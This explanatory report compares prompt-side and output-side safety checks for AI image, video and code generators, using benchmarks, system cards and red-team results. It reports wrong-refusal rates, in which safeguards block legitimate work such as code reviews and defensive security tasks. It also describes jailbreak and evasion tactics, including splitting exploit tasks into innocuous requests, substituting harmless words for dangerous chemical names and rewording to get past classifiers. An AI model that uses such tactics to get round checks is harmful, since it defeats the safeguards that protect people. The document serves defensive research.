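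The larger gap in thinking mode has two plausible causes. The system adds more of its own material in that mode, so the prompt reveals less about the picture. OpenAI also trained the thinking model with safe completions, which turn many harmful requests into harmless pictures. Openly harmful prompts would be the easiest to recognise and redirect, so the remaining violations would come from less obvious prompts.

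The two checks also tended to miss different pictures. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 2.9% in standard mode (12.7% × 22.8%) and 12.0% in thinking mode. The actual figures were only slightly higher, at 3.9% and 12.5%. When Xin and colleagues tested text, one moderation service that checked both prompts and responses missed the same attacks three times as often as independence would predict. Two checks may help more in image systems because they examine different kinds of material and because OpenAI uses different models for them.

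Because the two checks use different models, the test also does not isolate the effect of checking the image rather than the prompt. Neither check is a word list, but a model trained to reason about pictures may be better than the classifier that screens the text. The scoring also favours the image check. The grader looked for violations in the picture, so it could not count a harmful purpose that the picture did not reveal. The grader and the image check may also miss the same violations, because both judge pictures against the same policy.

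OpenAI published no false-positive rate for either check in this test, so the image check might have caught more harmful content partly by blocking more content overall. Users create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 3 million wrong blocks a week.

### Published rates of wrong refusals

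OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier image generator, reports wrong refusals, but its results combine prompt blocking with output blocking. OpenAI tested the system on thousands of conversations from human red teamers, thousands of synthetic ones, and a set of text prompts meant to resemble real use across its safety categories. It ran the tests with and without the chat model's own refusals, which come before either check.

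| Test set | Unsafe results, checks only | Wrong refusals, checks only | Unsafe results, with model refusals | Wrong refusals, with model refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 4.5% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 10.1% | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The chat model can refuse a request before an image is generated. In the human red-teaming set, its refusals cut unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrong refusals by 8.5 points. Wrong refusals rose most for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, from 8.3% to 20.5%. That category includes battle scenes in fiction and hateful symbols in history lessons, both of which OpenAI generally allows. On realistic prompts, the refusals had little effect on either rate.

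OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives separate results for the output check on a video generator. OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts through red teaming and ran them on a version of the model that tries to comply with everything. It graded the videos as unsafe or harmless, then measured how many of each its production system blocked.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos blocked |
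|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

In every category, OpenAI's system caught a larger share of harmful material than any image checker did in Jin and colleagues' test, though OpenAI was testing its own system against its own policy. Its rate of wrong blocks was not always lower, since GPT-4o flagged 2.9% of harmless pictures in that test and Azure's service only 0.1%. The harmless videos in OpenAI's test came from prompts that red teamers had written to probe the rules, so wrong blocks may be rarer in ordinary use. The card has no matching figures for prompt blocking. However, red teaming led OpenAI to adjust "prompt filters, blocklists, and classifier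 thresholds", so it still used blocklists alongside much more capable checks.

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 again reports the checks together, but it gives results by category. The main model showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant. For sexual content, the system blocked 89.1% of attempts and showed an unsafe picture in 0.5%. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, it blocked 10.2% and showed an unsafe picture in 2.9%. If every blocked attempt would have produced an unsafe picture, the checks stopped about 99% of unsafe sexual pictures but only 78% of those related to wrongdoing. The 78% figure is based on few cases, since the published percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, seven of which led to an unsafe picture.

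### The Grok episode

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that a picture and a few words were enough to undress children or put them in sexualised positions. It gives a total of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, linking to research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how ordinary photos posted online were used, and how the victims also included women, celebrities and politicians.

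Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexual deepfakes in January 2026, citing "deeply concerning reports". Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. At the start of January, X had warned that people who prompted Grok for illegal content would face consequences. X was threatening punishment after the fact, not checking prompts or outputs. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of prominent women and minors on 7 January.

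Later that month, Grok's developer, xAI, announced technical restrictions on image generation. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Users may have made some of those pictures before the restrictions, so their presence does not prove that the restrictions had failed. A check that runs only during generation does not affect pictures that a site already hosts.

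Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation in October, and the European Commission has been conducting its own. An EU ban on nudification tools, which make fake nude pictures from photos of clothed people, took effect in the first week of December.

Public sources don't show whether xAI was checking prompts, finished pictures or both when the abuse began, so the episode can't be counted as a failure of either check in particular. It does show that a user who supplies the photo can get an abusive edit with little text.

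### What a picture does not reveal

Some rules depend on facts outside the picture. A checker may detect that a picture shows a real person in swimwear, but it can't determine from the pixels whether that person agreed to it. For Sora 2, OpenAI dealt with this by recording consent. At launch, it blocked videos of real people except users who had opted in through a feature for sharing their likeness. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes stricter settings these users can turn on, including limits on major changes to their appearance and on embarrassing situations. The check then only has to establish who is shown and what that person has permitted.

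Classifiers can estimate age from a picture more easily than consent, but they still make errors. When OpenAI launched its 2025 image generator, it did not allow edits to realistic photos of children, so it needed an input check, a classifier that would find these photos among uploads. On a test set of almost 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but 20% of the pictures it labelled that way were mislabelled. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photos.

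Copyright is hard for both people and classifiers to judge. Jin and colleagues left it out of their test of the full system because people had difficulty verifying the detectors' decisions. A checker has to recognize the character, know that someone owns it, and decide whether the picture resembles it closely enough to matter. A prompt that names the character is much easier to catch, which is probably why, in Zhang and colleagues' test, the keyword list reduced risky results for cartoon characters from 82.6% to 3.0%, while NSFW-I left them at 82.3%.

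Prompt filters are also better at catching requests to imitate an artist's style. OpenAI's 2025 image generator refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. The artist's name appears in such a request but usually not in the picture, and many people with no connection to the artist paint in similar ways. If a user describes the brushwork and colours instead of naming the artist, both checks have little evidence to use.

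Whether a political picture is satire or fraud can depend on where it appears. A realistic picture of a minister shaking hands with a general is harmless in a film storyboard but misleading under a false headline, which the user may add after leaving the service. OpenAI acknowledges in the Sora 2 card that classifiers can't easily detect some deceptive content because it depends too much on context. The company relies partly on watermarks and on metadata recording where a video came from, which help people identify a fake after it spreads. Bullying can be hard to detect for a similar reason. OpenAI notes in its 2025 addendum that only the intended victim may recognise some pictures as abuse.

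### Harm spread over a video

A video checker can apply an image checker to individual frames, but its developers have to choose how many to examine. Suppose a video has 30 frames a second, and forbidden content appears for half a second. A checker that examines one frame every second has a 50% chance of examining one that shows the content. Examining one every half second guarantees that at least one will show it, though the checker might still misjudge that frame.

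Checking more frames also raises the chance of a false alarm. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless pictures in Jin and colleagues' test. If a system blocked a video whenever any of ten frames was flagged, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly block about 25% of harmless videos (1 − 0.971¹⁰). Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but an operator might still need a stricter standard for flagging each frame or a model that judges the frames together.

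A video can be harmful even when no single frame is. For example, showing a crowd, then a politician, then an explosion might falsely suggest that the politician caused the explosion. Speech can also change the meaning of footage that looks harmless. OpenAI's system for Sora 2 therefore scans the frames, written descriptions of the scenes and transcripts of the audio. A text classifier can judge a sequence from a description that summarises several seconds of video, but only if the description includes the detail that makes the sequence harmful.

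## How do the two checks compare in code generators?

Code generators can cause two kinds of harm. A model may write a program with a security flaw that nobody asked for and that an attacker may later exploit. It may also write a program designed to do damage, such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. A request for ransomware may reveal its purpose, which a prompt check can detect. Accidental flaws usually come from innocent requests, so a prompt check can't predict them.

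### A flaw that the prompt does not reveal

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks for a function that finds a customer's orders by name. The model might write this:

```
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The first line takes the name that a visitor typed, the second pastes it into a database query, and the third runs the query. This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the quoted name early and the database tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. A malicious visitor can use the same weakness, called SQL injection, to change the query and read every customer's orders. A safe version replaces the last two lines:

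```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

The database now receives the name separately and never treats it as part of the command. Both versions are responses to the same prompt, so a prompt check cannot allow one and block the other.

Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can tell them apart. The simplest kind searches for a risky pattern, such as query text joined to a variable with a plus sign. Another kind, taint tracking, marks data from outside the program as untrusted and follows it from line to line. Here it would follow `name` into `query` and raise a warning when `query` reached the database. The simple rule would also flag a harmless query that joins in a fixed table name. Taint tracking avoids that mistake, but it can fail to track the data if another file assembles the query.

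A pattern rule is close to a keyword list applied to the output. Such lists can work better on code than on ordinary language because code leaves less room for paraphrase. A programmer can rename every variable in the example, but the program still has to call a function that runs the query. Someone can hide the call by having the program assemble the function's name while it runs, but a model is unlikely to do this by accident.

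The operator can also return the warning to the model and ask for a corrected version instead of blocking the flawed code, so the programmer still gets a working function.

### How much static analysis finds

Meta's CodeShield, which the company included in its LlamaFirewall toolkit in 2025, is a static analyser for generated code. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), it covers more than 50 types of weakness and scans code in two stages. The second stage takes about 300 milliseconds, though in some production systems 10% of queries took longer.

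In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), Meta's researchers tested the underlying detector on 50 hand-labelled pieces of model-written code in each programming language. The detector found 79% of the insecure pieces, and 96% of the pieces it flagged were insecure. The second figure depends on how common insecure code is. If half the test pieces were insecure, the results imply a false-positive rate of about 3.3%. At that rate, about 56% of the warnings would be correct in a project where only 5% of the code was insecure.

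*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives a much less favourable picture. It compared analysers' warnings with each benchmark's test of whether a working program was secure. On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, 80.0% to 83.3% of the flagged programs from two Qwen models were insecure. But 81.1% to 87.3% of all the programs were insecure, so picking at random would have done about as well. On RiskyPy, another benchmark, the analysers found 80.0% to 93.8% of the insecure programs, but the benchmark's creators had chosen tasks whose solutions analysers tend to flag.

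The same selection problem may affect Meta's 79%, since its researchers used their own test cases. A static analyser finds the weaknesses that its rules describe, so it will look thorough on a benchmark built around those weaknesses. Many flaws have no fixed pattern. For example, a function that shows a customer's invoice may not check that the invoice belongs to that customer, even though every line in the function is safe by itself.

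### Code written to do damage

Well-written ransomware may pass every rule about insecure programming, so a check has to work out what the program does. The survey *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) argues that hand-written rules work well on known threats but struggle with new or heavily disguised malware. Language models can reason about a program's purpose and likely behaviour. A guard model might detect that a program encrypts a folder, deletes the originals and leaves a payment demand, even if each step is an ordinary file operation. However, a comment describing the program as a backup test could mislead it.

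Another approach is to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real files or networks, and record what it does. This can expose behaviour that is hard to see in the text, because disguised code still has to perform its actions when it runs. But a sandbox records only what happens during the test, so a program set to delete files next month will look harmless today. This is a practical case of the problem in Amer and colleagues' theorem, which led them to recommend monitoring programs as they run.

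*STELP* (2026) presents a system that limits what generated code can do. The operator lists the functions, packages and language features that a program may use, and can cap its running time and the depth of its loops. The system refuses anything outside these limits, whereas a keyword list lets through any wording its author didn't foresee.

STELP's developers compared it with CodeShield on a benchmark called InjectedHumanEval:

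| System | Malicious samples blocked | Harmless samples allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeShield | 68% | 93% |
| STELP | 100% | 98.1% |

Meta designed CodeShield to find insecure code, so the benchmark tested it on a somewhat different task. A list of permitted actions is also easiest to write for small, self-contained tasks. A program that runs a website needs permission to use files, a database and a network connection, and that is most of what a malicious program needs too.

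Malicious code can also come from an innocent request. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) pairs ordinary developer-style prompts with the code models wrote in response, which sent users to scam sites. A prompt check would miss this, as it would an accidental flaw, because the prompt contains no sign of either. A static analyser might miss it too, because code often connects to websites. An output check would need to recognise the address, and could sensibly do so using an up-to-date list of known scam addresses.

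### Security words in ordinary programming

Keyword lists work poorly on programmers' prompts because everyday technical phrases, such as "kill a process", "inject a dependency" and "deliver a payload", sound violent or criminal. The lists cause even more trouble for people who defend computer systems, who have to name the malware they want to detect and may paste in logs that contain an attacker's commands. An attacker can avoid all of these words by asking for a program that encrypts every file in a folder.

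Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports that commercial prompt filters made this type of mistake. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems. It tested three unnamed cloud platforms, using the same language model on each and setting every filter to its strictest level. The tests used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier research, and ended before 10 March 2025.

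| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Code-review requests among them | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Jailbreaks that produced harmful content with only the prompt filter on | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks that produced harmful content with only the output filter on | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Every harmless prompt that the first two platforms blocked was a request to review code. One blocked script only turned complicated data into two- or three-dimensional charts. Unit 42 suspects that the filters reacted to certain keywords or to the format of code. It doesn't report how many of the 1,000 prompts contained code, so the share of code reviews that each platform blocked is unknown. The output filters blocked at most two responses to harmless prompts on any platform.

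The output filters had few harmful responses to catch because, with the prompt filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks. Of the remaining 14, Platform 1's output filter missed 5 (36%), Platform 2's missed 1 (7%) and Platform 3's missed 6 (43%). The one Platform 2 missed was a request for a script to delete files permanently from a hard drive, followed by a string of unrelated technical terms. Platform 3 missed requests for a password-cracking program and for a feature that tracks people's location without consent.

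On these attacks, the prompt filters did as well as the output filters on one platform and better on the other two. The counts are small, most of the jailbreaks had nothing to do with code, and the strict settings probably caused more wrong blocks. The results still fit Wang and colleagues' tests, where checking responses instead of prompts did little to reduce successful attacks but raised fewer false alarms.

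### Tests that score prompts and code separately

*Poly-Guard* (2025) comes closest to testing the same check in both positions. It gives guardrails either a request alone or the request together with the model's response. Its code tests cover insecure code and biased code. The results for Amazon's Bedrock guardrail were:

| Bedrock guardrail | Request only | Request and response |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: harmful cases flagged | 31.3% | 71.1% |
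| Insecure code: harmless cases flagged | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| Biased code: harmful cases flagged | 27.3% | 19.7% |
| Biased code: harmless cases flagged | 0% | 0% |

Checking the response as well as the request more than doubled the detection of insecure code, but it also more than doubled the false alarms. Bedrock's detection rate was 4 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate on requests and 11 points higher on full exchanges. The two rates would be equal if a guardrail flagged cases at random, so Bedrock was only slightly better than random in either position. For biased code, checking the response made detection worse.

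Most guard models did poorly on requests for insecure code. Llama Guard 4 flagged 30.5% of the harmful requests and 4.9% of the harmless ones, while the larger version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.0% of the harmful ones. Their developers trained them mainly to recognise harmful conversations, which a request for a flawed login page doesn't resemble.

*Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) compares a prompt check with a code check on attacks that use misleading context to make a model write vulnerable code. The prompt check adds up points for suspicious phrasing, with a threshold of 7.5. An appeal to authority or to old systems scores 3 points, and a plea for simplicity or a mention of time pressure scores 2. A prompt with one appeal to authority and one to old systems would score 6 and pass, but adding a plea for simplicity would raise the total to 8, above the threshold.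 The check also looks for unusual text, suggestions that contradict the security requirements, and clusters of suspicious phrases just before a function. The code check combines static analysis with a comparison against code that the model wrote without the misleading context.

The prompt check detected 73.3% of the attacks with no false alarms, and the code check detected 67.8% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. This shows that weighted phrases can work well against a known style of attack. But the same researchers designed the attacks and chose the phrases, which gave the prompt check an advantage it would not have against an attacker who knew the scoring system. The two checks also use different methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of checking before generation rather than after.

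Other studies measure something else. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) uses 50 malware prompts from the RMCBench benchmark but records how often the attack succeeds, which depends on the model as well as its safeguards. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes that suitable benchmarks for malicious-prompt detectors are scarce, and adds two sets of 200 prompts. Its three static-analysis baselines, which included the widely used tools Bandit and Semgrep, gave inconsistent results across models and in several cases tended to rate harmless items as more suspicious than malicious ones.

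No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a plain prompt keyword list with a check on the resulting code. The case for output checks is therefore strongest for accidental flaws, where it follows from how the flaws arise. It is much less certain for malicious code.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards to their strongest models because these models can find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both published in September 2026, describe cascades that don't fit fully into either position.

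| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic | Fast classifiers decide whether a conversation concerns a restricted subject |
| Second stage | A trained language model helps decide whether to block the conversation | A reasoning model assigns the response to a type of threat |
| After a block | On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead | The user does not receive the response |

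Some of OpenAI's first-stage classifiers also read the model's internal activity. For higher-risk uses, if that activity suggests that harmful content is about to appear, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, runs another check on it, and then resumes or stops it. This causes less delay than checking every chunk before release.

When the classifiers block Fable 5.1, Anthropic has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer instead. This makes a wrong block less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. It also limits what a correct block achieves, since an attacker can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 will give. Anthropic found that the classifiers intervened so consistently on cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

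Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers for Fable 5, an earlier version, aim to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). They allow many low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but block a large share of them as a safety margin. The fourth group is ordinary defensive work, including debugging and log analysis, and any blocks there are likely to be mistakes.

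The size of the safety margin also affects programmers doing harmless work. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic measured this side effect for Fable 5.1 on real traffic. It sampled cybersecurity-related sessions from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers for Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model, did.

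OpenAI published figures for Astra's security work with standard access and with Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to repair it. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their own defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The results don't separate the model's refusals from blocks by the monitoring system, but together these safeguards stop nearly all such work by unverified users.

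OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

### When the code does not settle the question

A proof-of-concept exploit is the same program whether a bank's security team uses it on the bank's own server or a thief uses it on someone else's. Anthropic says the difference in high-risk cases is who is doing the work and with what authorisation, neither of which appears in the code. Both companies therefore relax the rules for people they have vetted. Anthropic, for example, exempts approved defenders from some of Opus 5's blocks, and companies can apply to use the model to test their own systems.

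The input is sometimes better evidence of a user's purpose than the output. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 can search for flaws in source code, the readable form in which programmers write software, but Anthropic's classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, the form that the software's users receive. Both searches might produce the same list of flaws, but people who maintain software normally have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The material supplied is therefore a rough clue to the user's purpose, though attackers can read open-source code and defenders sometimes have to examine a supplier's compiled program.

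Coding agents carry out long tasks by writing and running code in many steps. They give users more ways to split a malicious program into harmless-looking parts, the tactic Glukhov and colleagues described. OpenAI's threat model covers this splitting across sessions, accounts and products.

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, ran ten sessions in which its testers tried to reproduce known exploits. They split each task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without telling the model the target or the overall goal. When they did state the goal, the safeguards blocked the request. Six sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with the help of a second, less capable model that supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1's safeguards could not monitor that second model.

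Reviewing a whole conversation or account can reveal a pattern that may not show up in a single response. For instance, OpenAI may restrict or suspend accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits together. It also runs a separate monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions to detect when the agent exceeds the user's instructions. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. The monitor also can't connect the agent's steps when developers send requests without a lasting conversation identifier.

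## What have red teams found against systems with these checks?

Most benchmarks replay existing attacks, so they can't show how well a system resists people who study it and change their approach after each failure. Red teams test this by attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to measure and fix its weaknesses. Anthropic has published unusually detailed red-team results for systems that check both prompts and outputs. All of its checks are learned classifiers, so the results help show where to place a check and what it should examine, but they don't show how well word lists work.

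Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer most harmful questions in a subject area. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need correct, detailed answers to many questions in a row, and usually couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A method that works on one question in five is of little use to that person, but a universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model with no safeguards.

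### Classifiers trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The rules about harmless content are essential for limiting wrong refusals, because the classifiers use them to distinguish dangerous subjects from ordinary chemistry.

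A language model without safety training then writes prompts covering every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless responses. The researchers filter out accidental refusals and create more examples by translating the rest, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add new attacks invented by a model and harmless prompts written by contractors. The operator of a keyword list usually adds a new wording after someone has used it, whereas the researchers generate many wordings in advance and train the classifier to treat them alike. When the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain it.

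Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier on prompts and another on responses. They also trained the prompt classifier to block requests for coded or disguised answers, which the output classifier might not recognise because it receives only the response. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting each generally raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate.

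### Scoring a response token by token

After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

Sharma and colleagues train the classifier with a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to wrong estimates. Let y be 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let p_t be the estimate after t tokens. For a response of T tokens, the loss is

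L = λN + B(y, p_1) + B(y, p_2) + … + B(y, p_T).

B is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln p for a harmful response and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. Suppose the estimates after four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. If the response is harmful, the penalties are 2.30, 1.61, 0.36 and 0.11. Most of the loss comes from the low estimates at the start, so training teaches the classifier to recognise harmful responses early. If the response is harmless, the same estimates give penalties of 0.11, 0.22, 1.20 and 2.30, and most of the loss comes from the high estimates at the end. N is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token, and λ sets its weight. This penalty makes the classifier less likely to fit quirks of the training examples.

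The system can't take back a decision to stop. If the estimates are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, the user never sees the rest of the response, so the later drop to 0.3 makes no difference. Training can reflect this by replacing each estimate with the highest one so far, which gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. A brief false alarm then adds to the loss at every later token. But only the highest-scoring token receives a correction, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore shift gradually from one to the other:

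p_t = (1 − ω)s_t + ω max(s_1, …, s_t).

Here s_t is the classifier's direct estimate at token t, and ω rises from 0 at the start of training to 1 when training is three-quarters complete.

Cunningham and colleagues point out a weakness in penalising every token equally. Two responses may share a harmless opening before one turns harmful. The loss favours high estimates for the opening in the harmful response and low estimates for the same opening in the other. If the two cases are equally common, training pushes the estimate towards 0.5, although the opening is harmless.

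They address this in a later classifier, a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe gives each token a score z_t, which is positive if the text seems harmful and negative if it seems harmless. The penalty at each token then gets the weight

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / [exp(z_1/τ) + … + exp(z_T/τ)],

where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −4, −2 and 3, the weights are 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. The probe can therefore rate an opening as harmless at almost no cost, even if the response later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless response receives nearly all the weight. The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to cause a block. On a set of saved attacks, the probe let the fewest through when they used both changes.

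### The bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics and experienced red teamers, and counted as active the 183 who sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. Participants received a description of the system's design and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer the questions could earn up to $15,000.

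Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including small payments for answering surveys.

The researchers counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the average score for harmful detail of an unrestricted model, a version without safety training. None of the 113 reports reached that level on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question with at least half the unrestricted model's detail, but only four did so on the hardest.

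The researchers traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software bug. The output classifier had correctly flagged the text, but the bug let the system release up to 128 more tokens afterward.

The most successful participants mainly exploited the scoring. They made their questions sound harmless, or obtained very long answers that scored points for their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than the unrestricted model's. Attackers therefore still relied mainly on rewording, as they do against keyword lists, but to get past the classifiers they often had to reword so heavily that they ended up asking a different question.

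The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a system that refuses that much is hard to get past. The bounty showed that strict classifiers can withstand months of paid effort, but it did not show that classifiers lenient enough for a usable product can do the same.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how likely an attacker who gets only partial answers would be to finish a process with many steps. They assumed a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Based on their best red teamer's results, they assumed that 60% of answers would be fully detailed and the rest half-detailed. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. The chance of finishing 50 steps is about 0.0002% (0.77^50), compared with 7.7% (0.95^50) for someone using an unrestricted model.

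That is a reduction of about 36,000 times, and the researchers' simulation gives a median of about 100,000. The result depends heavily on treating the steps as independent. A real attacker who failed at one step could ask follow-up questions and try again, which would make the reduction much smaller. Sharma and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

### What each classifier contributed

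The researchers then replayed a random 10% of the participants' prompts with different parts of the system switched on. They counted an attack as successful if the answer reached at least half the unrestricted model's level of detail.

| Setup | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to be helpful | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
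| Safety training, prompt classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Even the unrestricted model gave a qualifying answer only 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

The prompt classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that still worked after safety training, and the output classifier then stopped three-quarters of the rest. These results don't show which classifier is better, because the researchers' discussion doesn't include a figure for the output classifier alone. Per 100 prompts, the output classifier stopped 1.5 attacks that the prompt classifier had missed, and it might also have stopped any number of the 12 that the prompt classifier caught, from none to all. Attack success with only the output classifier could therefore have been anywhere from 0.5% to 12.5%. The participants had also developed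 their prompts against both classifiers at once, and might have attacked either one differently on its own.

The test shows that a prompt check can be effective when it judges meaning. The classifier cut the rate from 14% to 2% before the model had written anything, a much larger improvement than safety training produced.

Sharma and colleagues next built an improved version that wrongly refused far fewer requests and used a set of rules about chemical weapons. They tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, after discarding any that failed to get harmful answers from an unrestricted model. The success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4% with both classifiers, and no single technique got answers to all ten target questions. The program that wrote the prompts did not adapt them to the classifiers' decisions, which made this test easier than the bounty in one respect.

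Part of the test used attack techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The output classifiers did better on these attacks than on familiar ones, although classifiers usually do worse on unfamiliar material. The researchers give two reasons. The techniques changed the prompts, so they were new to the prompt classifier, but the responses may still have resembled those the output classifiers had seen in training. The unfamiliar techniques also tended to make the model's answers worse, and the researchers suspect that this made the answers look more suspicious.

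If the first explanation is right, checking outputs has a real advantage, because a new disguise for a request doesn't have to produce a new kind of response. In the CodeChameleon tests, for example, the model decrypted a request and answered it plainly. The second advantage may not last, since Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks damage the answers of stronger models much less.

### The public demonstration

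From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

Four participants passed all eight levels, the first of them on the sixth day. One had a universal jailbreak. Another had a method that Anthropic considered borderline, because it required feeding the model parts of one answer and changing the approach for other questions. The other two used methods that were not universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

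Several of the most successful attacks disguised the request, the answer or both, for example by replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. That substitution would also defeat a keyword list on either prompts or responses.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who triggered them repeatedly and fix the weaknesses those users found. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that rerunning it properly would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

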